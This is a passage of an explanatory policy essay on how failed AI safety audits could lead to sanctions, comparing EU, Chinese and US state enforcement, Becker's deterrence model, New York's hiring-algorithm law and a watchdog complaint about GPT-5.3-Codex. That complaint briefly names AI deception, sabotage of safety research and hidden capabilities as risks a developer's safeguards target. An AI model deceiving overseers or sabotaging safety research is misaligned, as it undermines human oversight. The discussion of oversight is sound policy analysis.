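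Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT also expects organisations to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes the opposite view, that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing merely for show. Both effects are likely. A voluntary audit can go deeper at a company that wants to know the result, but a company that wants to hide a score of 88 will not volunteer for one.

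Government inspectors have no client to lose and can demand access. But their salaries are fixed in a field where companies pay very high salaries, and their superiors may want a national champion to succeed or a disfavoured company to fail. In Bova's model, when nobody knows how large the risks are, private auditors do better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without holding back harmless projects. That result holds only if the government keeps a strong capacity to monitor the industry, so it doesn't support doing without public experts.

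It would make sense for private firms to do the audits, a public body to assign the audits and pay for them from the levy, and a small government team to repeat part of the firms' work. The team would need enough skill to rerun a test and read a log, but not the hundreds of staff it would take to audit every developer itself. Politicians and the industry could still put pressure on the team. To make that harder, the law could require it to publish how far each auditor's scores differed from its own, so that a hospital group choosing a model, or a judge weighing an audit, could tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

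## From a failed audit to a sanction

A careful auditor, assigned by lot and paid from a levy, can establish that a model advertised at 91 scores 88. If the developer's safety framework promised 90, the developer has broken a commitment that the auditor has no power to enforce. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as Broadband Breakfast reports. Regulators and courts hold those tools, and their powers differ considerably between Europe, China and the United States.

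### Who can act at each step

An authority first has to learn of the 88. The European Commission can investigate a developer without waiting for the auditor to come forward. American state officials depend more on luck. California doesn't require an audit and Illinois won't until 2028, so an Attorney General may learn of a failed test from a whistleblower or a newspaper. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has asked people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

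The developer then gets a chance to reply. It may show that the auditor tested an outdated version, or that it has already fixed the fault. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments offered there legally binding. In an American state, the developer replies as a defendant in court or in settlement talks, as Pieces Technologies did in Texas.

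If the developer disputes the 88 or claims to have repaired the model, someone should run the test again, which the Commission has the power to do. In China, a company that fails the regulator's check adjusts its model and tries again, as the Hangzhou company did. The framework laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on lawsuits by the Attorney General, so the two sides would probably bring competing experts to court. New York may find a better way, because its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

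If the score of 88 stands, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. The state framework laws impose a fine for the breach but largely leave the repair to the developer. An Attorney General who wants a court to order a change may therefore prefer to sue under an older law. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, partly under its law on deceptive trade practices, and asked for an injunction as well as damages and up to $10,000 per violation.

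The widest gap in American law is in powers to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, and Chinese officials can block a launch. None of the three state framework laws lets an official withdraw a model because its score is too low. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act and the shutdown powers recommended in California are still proposals.

The Commission can impose a fine by its own decision, subject to review by the EU Court of Justice. A state Attorney General has to persuade a court to impose one, and the losing side can appeal. The hospital group needs neither the Commission nor an Attorney General if it wrote the score of 90 into its contract, but the contract covers only the system it bought.

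### What it takes to deter a breach

A developer may still decide that a fine is worth paying. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He wrote the benefit as

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is what the offender gains, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment in money, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For a company that cares only about the average outcome in dollars, this reduces to Y − p × f. If Y is the gain compared with obeying the law, a fine deters the breach when

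p × f > Y.

Suppose a developer could score 90 by delaying a release for one week, but is tempted to launch at 88. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. A developer of that size takes in about $1.25 billion a week. The gain from launching early is smaller than that, because the developer would keep selling its older models during the delay, many customers would buy the new one a week later, and serving them costs money. If the early launch is worth 4% of a week's revenue, the gain is $50 million.

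Under California's cap, the fine for one violation is at most $1 million, which the developer earns in about eight minutes. Under the European rule, 3% of $65 billion is $1.95 billion. The table shows how likely each fine has to be before it outweighs the gain:

| Gain from launching a week early | Chance needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $1.95 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.03% |
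| $50 million | Even certainty is not enough | 2.6% |
| $1.25 billion (all the week's revenue) | Even certainty is not enough | 64% |

If a Californian court counted each of the seven days as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $7 million, still far below $50 million. The European fine could also be smaller than it first appears, because the figure is a maximum and the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower than current turnover at a fast-growing company. If last year's turnover was $10 billion, the largest possible fine is $300 million, and the chance of receiving it has to exceed one in six for the expected fine to exceed $50 million.

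Audits raise p, the probability that a breach leads to a fine. For that to happen, the auditor must find the breach, the authority must act and its decision must survive any appeal. If the auditor finds 20% of breaches, the authority acts on half of those and three quarters of its decisions survive, p is 7.5%. An auditor who finds 80% raises p to 30%, but if the authority never acts, p is zero however good the auditor is. With the $1.95 billion fine, raising p from 7.5% to 30% increases the expected penalty from $146 million to $585 million. With the $1 million fine, the expected penalty rises from $75,000 to $300,000, and the developer still launches early. Better audits can never push the expected fine above the cap, which only a legislature can raise.

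Becker also showed why a government might want to run few audits. Investigators and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders care only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous one. Such a policy would be hard to defend for AI developers, since one false fail could ruin an honest company. It would also leave most failing models on sale, because few of them would be audited.

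An advantage of a suspension over a fine is that the regulator doesn't need to know how much the developer gained by launching a week early. Ten weeks off the market cost the developer roughly ten times what it gained from one extra week of sales, so the threat deters an early launch whenever the chance of suspension exceeds one in ten. This estimate is rough because the first week after a launch may be worth more than later ones. A suspension also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong.

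Successful deterrence can also undermine itself. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to training, with one AI system solving problems and another auditing its answers. The paper points out that stronger penalties deter misconduct but also reduce the incentive to audit, since an auditor weighs the effort of checking against the chance of finding something. Similarly, a regulator whose auditors report no misconduct for five years may have its budget cut, and developers would notice the cut.

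### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have those tools independently audited for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 published audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) later found 44 public reports by early November 2024, still very few for a city of that size.

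The employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies using the same software can disagree about whether it is covered. Some of the 391 may not have used such a tool. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

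Employers also had a reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit that reveals bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a badly biased tool complies by publishing the figures. In nearly all the published audits, the less-selected group did at least 80% as well as the most-selected one, which meets a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Perhaps most tools are that fair, but employers with worse results may not have published them.

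The city waited for complaints, and by September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, then reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department.

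If all 17 problems were real, the city caught about 6% of them. It had an enforcement workbook and a technology office that could have helped, but it didn't use them. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools. A law on alignment scores could avoid uncertainty about who is covered by using thresholds that an official can check, such as a developer's revenue, but it would still need officials who can understand an audit.

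### More inspections in Gujarat

The economists who ran the 2013 trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat also tested whether more frequent inspections would remedy weak enforcement. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the design in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 as a comparison group. Each of the 481 was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of inspection in each of the next three quarters, or about three inspections a year. Teams from the state regulator carried out the inspections but could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits.

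*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance increased only slightly when inspections more than doubled. The paper attributes this to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the paper's simulations, an inspection that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

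In the 2013 trial, assigning auditors to plants at random made the auditors more honest. This does not conflict with the 2018 result, because the 2018 trial randomized which plants got extra visits. A regulator can sensibly draw the auditor by lot and still send that auditor wherever it suspects the most trouble.

There are only about five frontier developers, so an AI regulator could audit all of them every year. It would use its discretion mainly to choose what to examine, such as an internal research model or a test that the developer repeated until it passed. Officials may also use this discretion to protect a favoured company, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator they studied had poor information about pollution, even though its choices were good on average. Keeping a few random checks would show the regulator what it misses when it follows its suspicions.

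### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards on such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

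OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

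A court would have to decide both what the framework meant and what the model could do. OpenAI weakened its position on the meaning by explaining the text only when it released the model the text was supposed to govern. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and doing the same with safety frameworks would encourage developers to write clearly. The factual question depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, but to obtain a penalty, the state would normally have to show that OpenAI broke its framework.

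The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Such silence can protect a company from the damage of an unproven accusation, but it also leaves other developers unsure whether they may interpret their own frameworks as generously as OpenAI did.

States have meanwhile used more familiar laws against AI companies. Many have sued over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites. These cases generally rely on consumer protection law, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

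### New York's enforcement unit

On 17 November 2026, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which should make such cases easier to bring. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office and enforce the state's laws on chatbots, data security and synthetic content. The Legal 500 describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. In late November, the unit was still hiring lawyers.

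The new office in the Department of Financial Services will handle the rules and registration. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for the office's staff and computer systems, that the office's first employee is a former general counsel of a compliance technology company, and that developers would begin registering in November. Registration should let New York State avoid the city's problem of not knowing whom its law covers. But the budget would pay for only about ten serious audits at $1 million each.

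New York has therefore improved its chances of finding and pursuing a breach, the p in Becker's formula. The fine for a violation still can't exceed $3 million, so a developer that gains $50 million by launching early could afford to lose the case.

### Obstacles, and what a regulator can do about them

AI companies release new models faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic followed Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 within three months, so a judgment that took a year could concern a model nobody uses any more. A court order should therefore bind the company and describe the forbidden conduct, so that every later model has to pass the same test.

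If the public needs protection before the case ends, an interim order can restrict the product until the authority or a court decides. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that a model discloses patients' records, and expects $20 million of harm a week if it does. Stopping the disclosures would prevent $16 million of expected harm a week. That would justify disconnecting the model from patient records at a cost of $2 million, but not a full suspension that cost users $50 million a week. Because the regulator may be wrong, the order should expire within weeks unless the regulator proves its case, and the developer should get a quick hearing.

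A developer can also gain time by disputing the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules for Local Law 144 largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may even leave out data from certain periods if it discloses that choice. Every open question gives the losing side an argument. The regulator can settle most of these questions in advance and have a second team, drawn by lot, repeat a disputed test. The order should stay in force during an appeal unless the appeal body finds a good reason to lift it, because automatic suspension would make each week of argument worth another $50 million to the developer in the example.

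Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a fine or withdrawal order won't retrieve it. Authorities can still tell commercial services to stop offering the model, which would reduce ordinary use but not stop a determined criminal. For grave dangers, the only adequate check is one done before publication. A developer could first offer the model for several months on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and release the weights only if the model behaves acceptably. This delays useful open research, so it makes sense mainly for the most capable models.

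Foreign developers are easier to regulate if they want local customers. The EU requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative there, with an exception for some open models, and the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. *Null Compliance* shows what can go wrong when the law puts the duty on local users instead. New York City could regulate employers but not software makers based elsewhere, and employers and their auditors usually lacked direct access to the systems and training data needed for an audit. A regulator should therefore make the foreign developer's cooperation a condition of selling to local companies. This condition gives it little power over a developer that has no local business and releases its weights for free.

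The remaining obstacle is political. If millions of people use a model at work, few officials will want to switch it off over two missing points, and the developer knows this. A regulator whose only serious power is a shutdown may end up doing nothing. Graduated sanctions give it something proportionate to do at each stage:

| What the developer did | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Missed the mark honestly, with no serious harm | Issues a notice and sets 30 days for repair and a new test |
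| Failed the new test | Imposes a daily fine and restricts the affected function |
| Hid results or refused access | Imposes a much larger fine and blocks new releases until the auditor has the records |
| Kept failing, or created a grave danger | Suspends the model |

The steps should depend on how dangerous the failure is as well as on the number of offences. A model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon should go straight to the last row, while one that misses a minor target for the third time probably shouldn't.

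Blocking a new release is often easier than withdrawing an old one, because existing users lose nothing they already have. The threat of a blocked release pushed Volkswagen to confess. An AI regulator can make the same threat only if developers need permission to launch. China's filing system lets officials block services for the public, but neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require a frontier developer to get approval before release.
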